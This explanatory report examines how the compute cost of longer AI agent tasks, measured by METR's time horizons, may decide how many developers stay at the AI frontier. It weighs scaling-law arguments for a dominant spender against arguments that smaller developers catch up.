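# How the compute cost of longer AI agent tasks shapes the number of frontier developers

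## Task horizons, compute and the developers at the frontier

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. In 2019 the best models could manage tasks that take a person a few seconds. By 2026 agents were finishing some software tasks that take a skilled person a full working day or more. The computing power ("compute") behind the models grew steeply over the same years, and so did its cost. If longer tasks need more compute, that cost may limit how many developers can stay at the frontier. One company might outspend the rest and leave them behind, a handful might stay within a few months of each other, or cheaper chips and better methods might spread so widely that the number of frontier developers keeps growing. The outcome could affect how hard developers race and whether safety depends on the conduct of one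 company or of many.

A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is at or close to the highest capability reached so far. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4), and the leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. The best models with freely downloadable weights come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot and are some months behind. xAI, Meta and Alibaba also train large models.

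### How the time horizon works

The most widely used measure of agents' ability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring an agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve gives the agent a stated chance of success, usually 50%.

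Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals doing them. One of the shortest, a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, is rated at three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, with the rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run thirty times faster on graphics chips. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human time.

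The agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. The fit adjusts two numbers for each agent, h and β. When t equals h, p is one half for any β, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Together with h, it also determines the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For an agent with h at ten hours and β at 0.86, the formula gives an 88% chance of success on a one-hour task, 80% on a two-hour task and 20% on a fifty-hour task. This agent's 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is typical. Kwa and colleagues found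 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that an agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall even though the agent has improved on very long tasks, because the curve has flattened.

An agent's "time horizon" measures the length of the tasks it can complete by how long they take a human, not by how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its results, reports that agents work several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, and success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and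 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task does not make it longer, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

The human in METR's comparison is more like a new hire than an experienced maintainer. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers to make the fixes, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A task rated at eight hours on METR's scale may therefore take an hour for someone who knows the system.

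### The trend, from seven months to about four

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, in early 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Across the models in between, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At 80% success, the doubling time was 204 days. They trusted the growth rate more than any single model's horizon because, if the suite's tasks at some length happen to be easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high but the growth rate hardly changes.

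The latest models in that study were already above the trend line. In January 2026 METR issued a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones, and the doubling time for models since 2024 fell to about four months. At that rate the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubles every seven months. One explanation for the speed-up is that developers were expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. If this explanation is right, the pace should ease once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of all compute.

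Forecasters who knew the data well still guessed too low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in mid-January 2026 that the longest task horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In early March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast already looked much too conservative, since METR had by then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours.

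METR published its next revision on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than any in the earlier suite. Growth on tasks that a program can check stayed exponential, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier were clearly below it. The steep trend therefore applies to work that a program can check, which is also where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

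### Why the earlier suite gave out above 16 hours

To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs shorter tasks that the agent mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. By early 2026 it had almost no tasks hard enough for the second group. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less. The revised suite had only 19 software tasks longer than that, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. If horizons double every four months, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take more than a year.

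With so little data on the longest tasks, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR (2026) showed this in March with a small experiment on Opus 4.6. It changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, a better result than the real one, and refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because occasional failures on trivial tasks had been making the curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches the 50% line later. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the figure to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it removed a few machine-learning problems at which the model was unusually good.

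The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimated times are likely to be ones whose length somebody overestimated, which inflates the measured horizons of the strongest models. METR thought correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR put a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

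*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, carries the uncertainty in human task times through to the final results. It finds that the doubling time is robust but the absolute horizons are not. No variation of the analysis changed doubling times by as much as 10%. But if the timed professionals were all faster or slower than a typical expert by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raises horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's suggested correction for noise would lower them by about as much, so the published figures could be too high or too low.

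The way METR assigned tasks to professionals is a possible source of bias that remains untested. If the strongest professionals got the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are relative to the easy ones, and the estimated doubling time could be wrong.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes and climbs almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. If some doublings are easier than others, a cost estimate has no reason to assume that each takes the same amount of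 extra compute.

The human times are the fragile part of the measurement, but they matter less for comparing developers. An error in them shifts the leader's horizon and its rivals' horizons together, which leaves the lag between them, in months, roughly unchanged. Errors specific to one model, such as the effect of those few machine-learning problems on Opus 4.6, do not cancel. A 40% cut in one model's horizon amounts to about three months of progress at the recent pace, which is about the size of the lead one would want to detect.

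### Horizons on real work

The absolute numbers matter for judging what agents can do in a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracked how coding agents performed in the company's own research. The agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference systems, the software that runs finished models.

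*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data from OpenAI and Google to make the sharpest recent criticism of the METR trend. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, METR-style estimates for comparable models are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. The figures imply an 80% horizon on real work of around 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and slower growth from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

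The METR figures in this comparison were converted from a general capability index, not measured directly, and some of the tasks that employees give an agent may be impossible for anyone. Even so, the gap is too large for the conversion alone to explain, and it is much wider at 80% success than at 50%. If an agent completes nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks but reaches 80% success only on 12-minute tasks, its success rate falls far more gradually with task length on real work than on METR's suite, with easy and hopeless jobs mixed together at every length.

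A statistical argument supports the same conclusion. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, and *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that allowing for the spread of difficulty would cut the 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. The same analysis finds that this changes forecast dates by no more than about a year, because it lowers the whole line without changing its slope. Naam's finding of slower growth is the more serious challenge because it concerns the slope, but it rests on a few months of data from inside two companies.

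### Three uses of compute

Developers use compute in three ways, and each limits the number of frontier developers differently. Training compute is the number of computing operations used to produce a model, both in pretraining, when the model learns to predict large amounts of text, and in the reinforcement learning that follows. A developer pays for it once per model, however many people use the model, so it is a fixed cost of entry. Experiment compute is used to test ideas before and between the big training runs. Training and experiments together make up a developer's R&D compute. A company that could afford one large run but no experiments would have to take its methods from others.

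Inference compute is the compute used to run a finished model. It grows with the number and length of tasks, and customers can pay for it as they go. Udinmwen puts top researchers' bills for running agents at up to $23,000 a day. A measured time horizon depends on the inference budget as well as the model, because METR limits how much text an agent may process in each attempt. METR checks afterwards whether the limit was high enough.

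Raw operations are a poor measure for comparing models across years, because methods improve. Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from that progress. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, and a year later trains a successor with three times as many. If better methods have meanwhile halved the compute needed for any given capability, the successor's effective compute is 3 × 2 = 6 times that of the first model. A rival that also started at 10^26 operations and learned the same methods, but did not increase its training compute, would have doubled its effective compute. It would still have gone from being level with the leader to having a third of the leader's effective compute.

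The multiplication assumes that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one, and that the rival learns it. Even if both assumptions hold, a threefold gap in effective compute could mean a lag of weeks or years, depending on how strongly the time horizon responds to compute. The historical trend alone is not enough to determine this, because compute and methods improved together.

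## The case that the biggest spender pulls ahead

The argument that compute will leave one developer in front is that more training compute makes agents more reliable, with no obvious point at which it stops doing so. A long task gives an agent many chances to make a fatal mistake, so a small drop in its mistake rate lets it finish much longer tasks. A developer that keeps outspending a rival should therefore have agents that can finish longer tasks than the rival's, by a widening margin.

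### From fewer errors to longer tasks

Suppose a task consists of n steps, an agent fails each step with probability ε, the steps are independent and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is then (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε

The approximation holds when ε is small. At a 50% success rate, an agent that fails one step in 100 can manage 69 steps, and an agent that fails one in 200 can manage 138, so halving the error rate doubles the task length. On a test of single steps, the same two agents would score 99% and 99.5%, which looks as if there is little room left to improve. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derived the formula to show that small gains in single-step accuracy can produce large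 gains in task length.

Sinha and colleagues also tested this on real models, using a task so simple that it required no planning or knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones. The benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, although four sizes per model family were too few to fit a scaling law.

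*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a July 2026 MIT workshop paper by Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, connects this formula to compute. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and the reducible part of the loss falls as a power of training compute. If an answer needs T correct tokens in a row, its error rate is roughly the loss times T, as long as that product is small. Error therefore falls as the same power of compute, C^(−α). Since length is proportional to 1/ε, the horizon rises as C^α, with no ceiling.

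Researchers have measured an exponent α of about 0.15 for pretraining, so halving the error takes about 90 times as much training compute. Halving it again takes another factor of 90.

### Meek and mighty metrics

Whether such a lead lasts depends on how one measures it. Fogelson and colleagues compare a leader that raises its spending every year with a fixed-budget developer that gains only from cheaper hardware and better shared methods. Both start with effective compute C₀. The fixed-budget developer's grows by a factor a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b. A metric P, which turns effective compute into a score, is meek if

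P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as the number of years t grows

for every b > a > 1 and every starting point. The name comes from the biblical promise that the meek shall inherit the earth. On a mighty metric the gap does not vanish, though it may settle at a constant instead of widening. In both cases P has to be smooth and must never fall as compute rises.

Any metric with an upper limit is meek, since both developers end up at the same limit. Suppose instead that a metric P grows without bound, and its slope, plotted against log log C (the logarithm of the logarithm of compute), eventually only rises or only falls. Fogelson and colleagues prove that P is then meek if and only if it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C) / log log C tends to zero.

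The boundary case is log log C because both budgets grow exponentially. The logarithms of the two developers' effective compute are t·ln(b) + ln(C₀) and t·ln(a) + ln(C₀), and the difference between them grows every year. After a second logarithm, the difference approaches a constant, ln(ln b / ln a), as t grows. On any measure that grows more slowly than log log C, the gap shrinks toward zero.

Very few quantities of practical interest grow as slowly as log log C, which would rise by only 0.69 if compute went from 10^26 to 10^52 operations. Adding a fixed number of minutes to the time horizon with each tenfold increase in compute would be enough to make the horizon a mighty metric. As a power of compute, it easily exceeds the boundary. A slowdown in spending would not change the classification, as long as compute still grows as some power of time.

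### How far a fixed budget falls behind

Fogelson and colleagues built a stylised projection to show what a mighty metric could mean. Two developers start level in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. One keeps its budget fixed, while the leader triples its investment each year. For both, hardware improvements multiply compute per dollar by 1.36 a year, and better methods multiply effective compute by 2.8. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.8-fold a year and the leader's 11.4-fold. Since ln(3.8) / ln(11.4) is about 0.55, the fixed-budget developer follows the leader's path at about 0.55 times the leader's speed.

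The path itself comes from METR's older trend, with a 50% horizon of one hour in early 2025 and a doubling every seven months. Working through the constants gives these results:

| Years after March 2023 | Leader's horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Ratio of horizons | Lag | Ratio of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 1 | none | 1 |
| 4 | 11.4 hours | 1.3 hours | 8.5 | 1.8 years | 81 |
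| 8 | 1,320 hours | 18 hours | 73 | 3.6 years | 6,561 |

By the eighth year, the leader's agents could take on about eight months of full-time work, while the other developer's agents could take on about two days. The other developer falls more than five months further behind every year.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The leader's path is already out of date, since it puts the frontier at about three hours in early 2026, when METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. With a four-month doubling time and the other growth rates unchanged, the ratio of horizons would grow 2.6-fold each year instead of 1.7-fold.

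The projection is also based on attributing the whole historical trend to effective compute, which implies an exponent of about 0.49, roughly three times the 0.15 that follows from pretraining loss. With an exponent of 0.15, a leader that outspent the fixed-budget developer 6,561 times over would have a horizon about four times as long, rather than 73 times. The derivation from error rates therefore supports the claim that the leader's horizon would be longer, but the projected size of the gap comes entirely from the trend. Reinforcement learning and better tools may explain why horizons have grown faster than pretraining loss alone would suggest. If so, the benefit of extra spending depends on how much of that progress money can buy.

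The projection leaves out an effect that favours the leader. Earlier work from the same MIT group found that many improvements in method help large training runs more than small ones.

### When any lead pays

A developer can also profit from ranking first, however small its lead. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. Such a positional reward falls outside the division into meek and mighty because it depends on both developers' scores. Even on a bounded test where the two scores converge, the bigger spender stays very slightly ahead and could win the contract every time. Computer security is somewhat similar, because an attacker's model has to get past an actively defended system rather than meet a fixed standard.

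In most real contests, chance sometimes lets the weaker competitor win. In a standard model of games, a player with strength x beats one with strength y in x/(x + y) of games. Researchers have found that strength in board games such as Hex and Connect Four rises as a power of training compute. If AI developers followed the same pattern, a leader whose compute advantage kept growing would eventually win almost every contest against a developer with a fixed budget, but only slightly more than half against a rival with nearly as much compute. Winner-takes-all rewards would therefore help a dominant spender most. Between close rivals, a different developer could win the prize with each new model.

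### Steps in a real task depend on one another

The error formula treats every step as equally risky. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data. He pointed out that if agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, the 50% horizon would be a half-life, and the 80% horizon would be about a third as long. The 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured are even shorter, so success falls more gradually with task length than it would at a constant failure rate.

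*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) replaces the constant failure rate with a more flexible curve. Its shape parameter, k, is 1 when the failure rate is constant and smaller when the rate declines as the task goes on. For AI models k was around 0.6, with little change from older models to newer ones, and for humans it was 0.37. Progress came from the curve's other parameter, which lowers the failure rate throughout the task. This helps the argument from compute, because if compute acts on that second parameter, every horizon, whether at 50% or 80% success, rises in the same proportion and the power law still holds.

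But a declining failure curve across many tasks does not prove that agents become less likely to fail as a single task proceeds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Zhao also tested whether a step is as easy in a long task as in a short one. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result, and the 24-step chains were the first halves of the 48-step chains. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain stopped there, but in only 573 when it continued to step 48. For a second model, with chains of 48 and 96 steps, accuracy on the shared steps dropped by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect.

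In the first of these experiments, doubling the task's length roughly doubled the share of runs that went wrong in the first 24 steps, from 13% to 28%. If every doubling of length also doubled the error rate per step, the chance of success would fall exponentially with n², and halving the underlying error would lengthen the horizon by 41% instead of 100%. Extra compute would then lengthen the horizon less than the simple formula implies, but the horizon would still be a power of compute and the metric would still be mighty.

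A minimum error rate that compute cannot reduce would damage this case far more. If ambiguous instructions or unreliable tools spoiled one step in 10,000 however good the model was, the 50% horizon could never exceed about 6,900 steps, and the biggest spender's lead would shrink as other developers approached that limit. Scaling laws for loss include an irreducible term, which the derivation from loss to error sets aside. METR's data show no sign of a ceiling so far on tasks that a program can check, but work that depends on other people's judgement may well have one.

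### Agents that repair their mistakes

The formula also assumes that agents never correct their mistakes. If an agent corrects a share r of its errors, its effective error rate falls from ε to ε(1 − r), and its horizon grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r). Correcting a quarter of errors lengthens the horizon by a third, and correcting nine-tenths makes it ten times as long.

Current agents are closer to the first figure. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' own failed attempts at long desktop tasks up to or beyond the decisive error, then handed control back without a hint. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 24% of these states, GPT 5.5 from 22% and Kimi-K3 from 12%. None of three smaller open models reached 5%. Most of the errors gave no immediate warning, and they stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the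 example of a missing filter in an early database query, which can spoil every later result while the results still agree with each other. In the replays, no model recovered when given control 25 steps after the error, by which time the relevant screenshot had dropped out of view.

These results suggest that stronger models both make fewer errors and repair more of them, although each model faced its own failures rather than a common set. However, after training on examples of repaired mistakes, an open model with only 35 billion parameters recovered from 14.9% of Kimi-K3's failed states, more than Kimi-K3 itself did. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) argues that success on long tasks depends less and less on the underlying model and increasingly on the harness, the software around the model that catches failures and divides up the work. A developer can write or copy a harness without paying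 for a giant training run.

In the most extreme demonstration, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. Their system called the model separately for each move and sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If a single call is wrong 1% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance that the wrong answer wins such a vote is about one in a million. Using a few times the inference compute therefore cuts the error nearly 10,000-fold, while under the scaling law for loss, halving the loss takes 90 times the training compute. For a task of s steps, the total inference compute grows only as s·ln(s).

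The puzzle suited the method unusually well because it was already divided into steps, the researchers put the winning strategy in every prompt, and the model's mistakes on different calls were nearly unrelated. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting brought only marginal gains on their addition task. In most software projects, working out the steps is a large part of the job, and an agent that chooses the wrong plan will fail even if it carries out every step correctly. Voting therefore weakens the case for big spending much more when a task is long but routine than when the difficulty lies in deciding what to do.

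### A rival that also keeps spending

The projection's most important assumption is that the other developer never raises its budget. No serious contender for the frontier keeps its budget fixed. Suppose instead that a rival has half the leader's compute, also triples its investment each year, and has the same access to new methods. The leader then always has twice the rival's compute. At 11.4-fold growth a year, the leader gains a factor of two in about three and a half months, so the rival stays that far behind throughout. With the projection's exponent, the rival has a horizon of about seven hours when the leader reaches ten, and about 710 hours when the leader reaches 1,000. The gap grows from about three hours to about 290, even though the rival is no further behind in time.

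If the rival's investment started at the same level as the leader's but grew 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the lag would lengthen by less than a month each year and reach about seven months after eight years. The fixed-budget developer falls 3.6 years behind because its spending doesn't grow at all. That result is a good reason to doubt that a university or a small company can stay at the frontier of long tasks on a constant budget, but it is little evidence about whether one of several rich companies will leave the others behind.

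The leader also cannot triple its spending every year indefinitely. At that rate, a developer that spent $100 million on a training run in 2023 would have to spend about $8 billion in 2027 and $656 billion in 2031. Fogelson and colleagues accept that the pattern holds only while revenue grows fast enough to justify the spending. If revenue grows too slowly, the gap in compute could begin to shrink, and the leader's advantage on even a mighty metric would shrink with it.

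## The case that smaller developers catch up

If halving a model's error takes about 90 times as much training compute, the biggest spender gets less improvement from each dollar than from the one before. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that these diminishing returns eventually cancel almost any advantage in spending. They expect a developer whose budget never grows to end up with models nearly as good as the leader's, because cheaper hardware and better methods will let the same budget train better models.

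### How the gap in loss opens and closes

The argument is about loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. Gundlach and colleagues use a standard scaling law in which loss equals A·C^(−α) + L₀. Here C is effective compute, A is a constant, α is 0.155 and L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Two developers start with the same effective compute, C₀. One has $1,000 for training and never raises its budget, while the other spends more every year. After t years, the difference between their losses is

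ΔL(t) = A·C₀^(−α) × [(g_h·g_a)^(−αt) − (g_h·g_a·g_i)^(−αt)]

L₀ is the same for both developers, so it cancels. The factor g_h, the yearly growth in compute per dollar, is set at 1.4, in line with Moore's law. The factor g_a, for better methods, is 2.8, so better methods alone double effective compute about every eight months. Both developers benefit from these two factors, but only the leader also has g_i, the growth of its own spending. The compute behind the largest models grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, and dividing by 1.4 to take out cheaper hardware gives a g_i of 3.57. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

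The spending figure has held up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research institute's findings on AI trends, shows that as of November 2026, Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although those totals include more than training compute.

Both terms in the brackets decay exponentially, the first by 19% a year and the second by 34%. They start equal, so the gap is zero. It widens while the leader's loss is falling faster, and narrows once the leader has so little reducible loss left that its rival's is falling faster. The peak comes when the two are falling at the same speed. Setting the derivative of ΔL to zero gives

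g_i^(αt) = ln(g_h·g_a·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_a)

and taking logarithms gives the time of the peak:

t = ln[ln(g_h·g_a·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_a)] / (α·ln g_i)

With the constants above, the gap peaks after 0.658 / 0.197, or about 3.3 years. By then the leader is spending 70 times as much as the other developer, and the gap equals about 24% of the reducible loss they both started with. The gap does not fall to half its peak until the tenth year, and then it halves every three to four years.

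How fast the leader raises its spending hardly affects when a developer with a fixed budget is furthest behind. That point comes after 3.5 years with threefold growth and 3.3 years with fourfold growth. The scaling exponent matters far more, since an older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057 puts the point at 9.1 years. The years are counted from when the fixed budget was last enough to build a frontier model. With the main constants, a developer that froze its budget at GPT-4's level in March 2023 would have been furthest behind in mid-2026.

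A shrinking difference in loss is a weak form of catching up. In year 20, the fixed-budget developer reaches the loss that the leader had in about year 10, and its lag keeps growing. The ratio between their reducible losses also grows, from 1.9 when the difference peaks to 7 after ten years and 52 after twenty. If errors are proportional to reducible loss, the leader makes about a fiftieth as many errors by year 20, even though the difference in loss has almost vanished.

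The formula also favors the fixed-budget developer by assuming that it gets every improvement in method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up by inventing better methods, copying them or training on a rival's outputs. In it, Anson Ho guessed that they could narrow the gap severalfold but probably not close it. If the fixed-budget developer's methods improved only 1.67-fold a year, half the leader's pace on a logarithmic scale, the gap in loss would peak about two-thirds higher. It would still close, but in the long run it would take over five years to halve.

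### Tasks of several steps

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much text an ideal observer would have to read to tell, with a 5% risk of error, which of two models predicts it better. The observer needs about 2.65/ΔL tokens, where ΔL is the difference between the models' loss per token. With their constants, that is 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and about 220 after twenty years. They took this increase as a sign that the models become hard to tell apart. But 220 tokens is only a few paragraphs, and an agent on a long task produces far more, so a tiny difference per token can add up.

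Their own analysis of longer tasks supports the same conclusion. They converted loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to religion, and modelled tasks that require two or five correct answers in a row. The more answers a task required, the longer the leader kept its advantage. The leader's peak advantage also shrank, but mainly because no model in their data scored above 80%, which caps the chance of five correct answers in a row at 0.8⁵, or 33%.

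Suppose the leader gets 99% of single steps right and another developer gets 95%. On a 20-step task, they succeed 82% and 36% of the time. Some years later, they get 99.9% and 99% of single steps right. The gap on single steps has shrunk from four points to less than one, but the gap on the 20-step task is still 16 points, at 98% and 82%.

### What the authors doubted, and how they revised the claim

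The scaling law describes models that learn from a fixed body of human writing. Gundlach and colleagues explained convergence by arguing that predicting such text takes a limited number of abilities, and that larger models learn increasingly rare ones. They were unsure whether this argument would hold for reinforcement learning or for models trained on data they generate themselves, since both can teach skills that human text does not contain. Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of what agents can do on long tasks, so this doubt applies to the models whose time horizons METR measures.

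Their second doubt concerned competitive settings, where a small edge can decide who wins and a developer with ever more compute might keep pulling away. Average loss can also obscure whether a model has learned a whole skill. Very little text involves elementary arithmetic, but a model must learn the rules to predict that text.

In January 2026, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* still presented the original conclusion that even drastic differences in investment produce only modest differences in important capabilities. Lynch had earlier described scale to Murray as "a short-term strategy" in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*.

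By July all three authors had narrowed the claim. They joined Fogelson and Brown in writing the paper that divides metrics into "meek" and "mighty" and treats convergence in loss as a special case. They now expect capabilities to spread widely in some fields and stay concentrated in others.

### Why a ceiling closes the gap

A weaker version of the original claim is still provable: the gap closes on any measure that has an upper limit. Suppose a score P never falls as compute rises, and let M be its least upper bound. For any margin δ > 0, however small, some finite amount of effective compute brings P above M − δ. Both developers' effective compute grows exponentially, so both eventually pass that amount. From then on, both scores lie between M − δ and M, so the gap is smaller than δ.

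The proof works for any difference in spending growth, but it puts no limit on how long convergence takes. It also assumes that the same curve relates compute to scores for every developer. A leader whose private data raised its maximum score could keep a permanent advantage.

Success on tasks of a fixed length has a ceiling of 100%, so it is a meek metric even though the time horizon is a mighty one. The stylised projection, in which the leader triples its investment every year and the other developer never raises its budget, shows both at once. Applying METR's logistic curve to the two horizons gives these success rates, with the leader's first:

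| Task length | After 4 years | After 8 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% and 56% | 99.8% and 92% | over 99.9% and 99% |
| 4 hours | 71% and 28% | 99% and 79% | over 99.9% and 97% |
| 40 hours | 25% and 5% | 95% and 34% | 99.9% and 83% |

On one-hour tasks, the gap between the leader and the fixed-budget developer peaks at 34 points after about three and a half years, then falls to 7 points by year eight. Over the same eight years, the leader's horizon grows from equal to the fixed-budget developer's to 73 times as long. On 40-hour tasks, the gap widens until the seventh year, when it reaches 66 points. Each tenfold increase in task length delays the fixed-budget developer by another three and a half years, so it is always far behind on some longer task.

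Even on one-hour tasks, whether the other developer catches up depends on whether one compares successes or failures. Out of 1,000 such tasks, the leader's agent fails 109 in the fourth year and the other developer's fails 437. In the eighth year, they fail about two and about 76. The difference in success rates has shrunk, but the ratio of failures has grown from 4 to 37. A customer who can cheaply check and redo the work may hardly notice the difference, while one for whom each failure is expensive has more reason than before to pay for the leader's agent.

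Fogelson and colleagues give chess engines as an example of convergence that has already happened. People were once surprised that a computer could beat Garry Kasparov, and now any cheap smartphone can beat a world champion. The strongest engines may keep improving for a long time. That improvement still matters in matches between engines, but it makes no difference to someone who only wants to beat humans.

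### Small models and small developers

Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens quickly narrowed the gap with the best models at any price. When they compared models of a fixed size instead, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

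Convergence by price is quick because the cost of running a model of a given quality was falling at least ninefold a year, much faster than the cost of training one. A user with a small budget can therefore soon afford to run a model that was recently at the frontier, if somebody with a large budget has trained it and made it available.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the performance of frontier models from six to twelve months earlier. Whether the gap is shrinking depends on the test. Between October 2023 and August 2025, the gap between such models and the frontier shrank from 24 points to 5 on MMLU-Pro, where the best models were already scoring 87%. It grew from 9 points to 16 on a composite index of several tests, where the best score was only 69. This difference would be expected if frontier models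 were near the ceiling of the first test but not of the second. The small models behind the August 2025 figures came from LG and Alibaba, which are not small developers.

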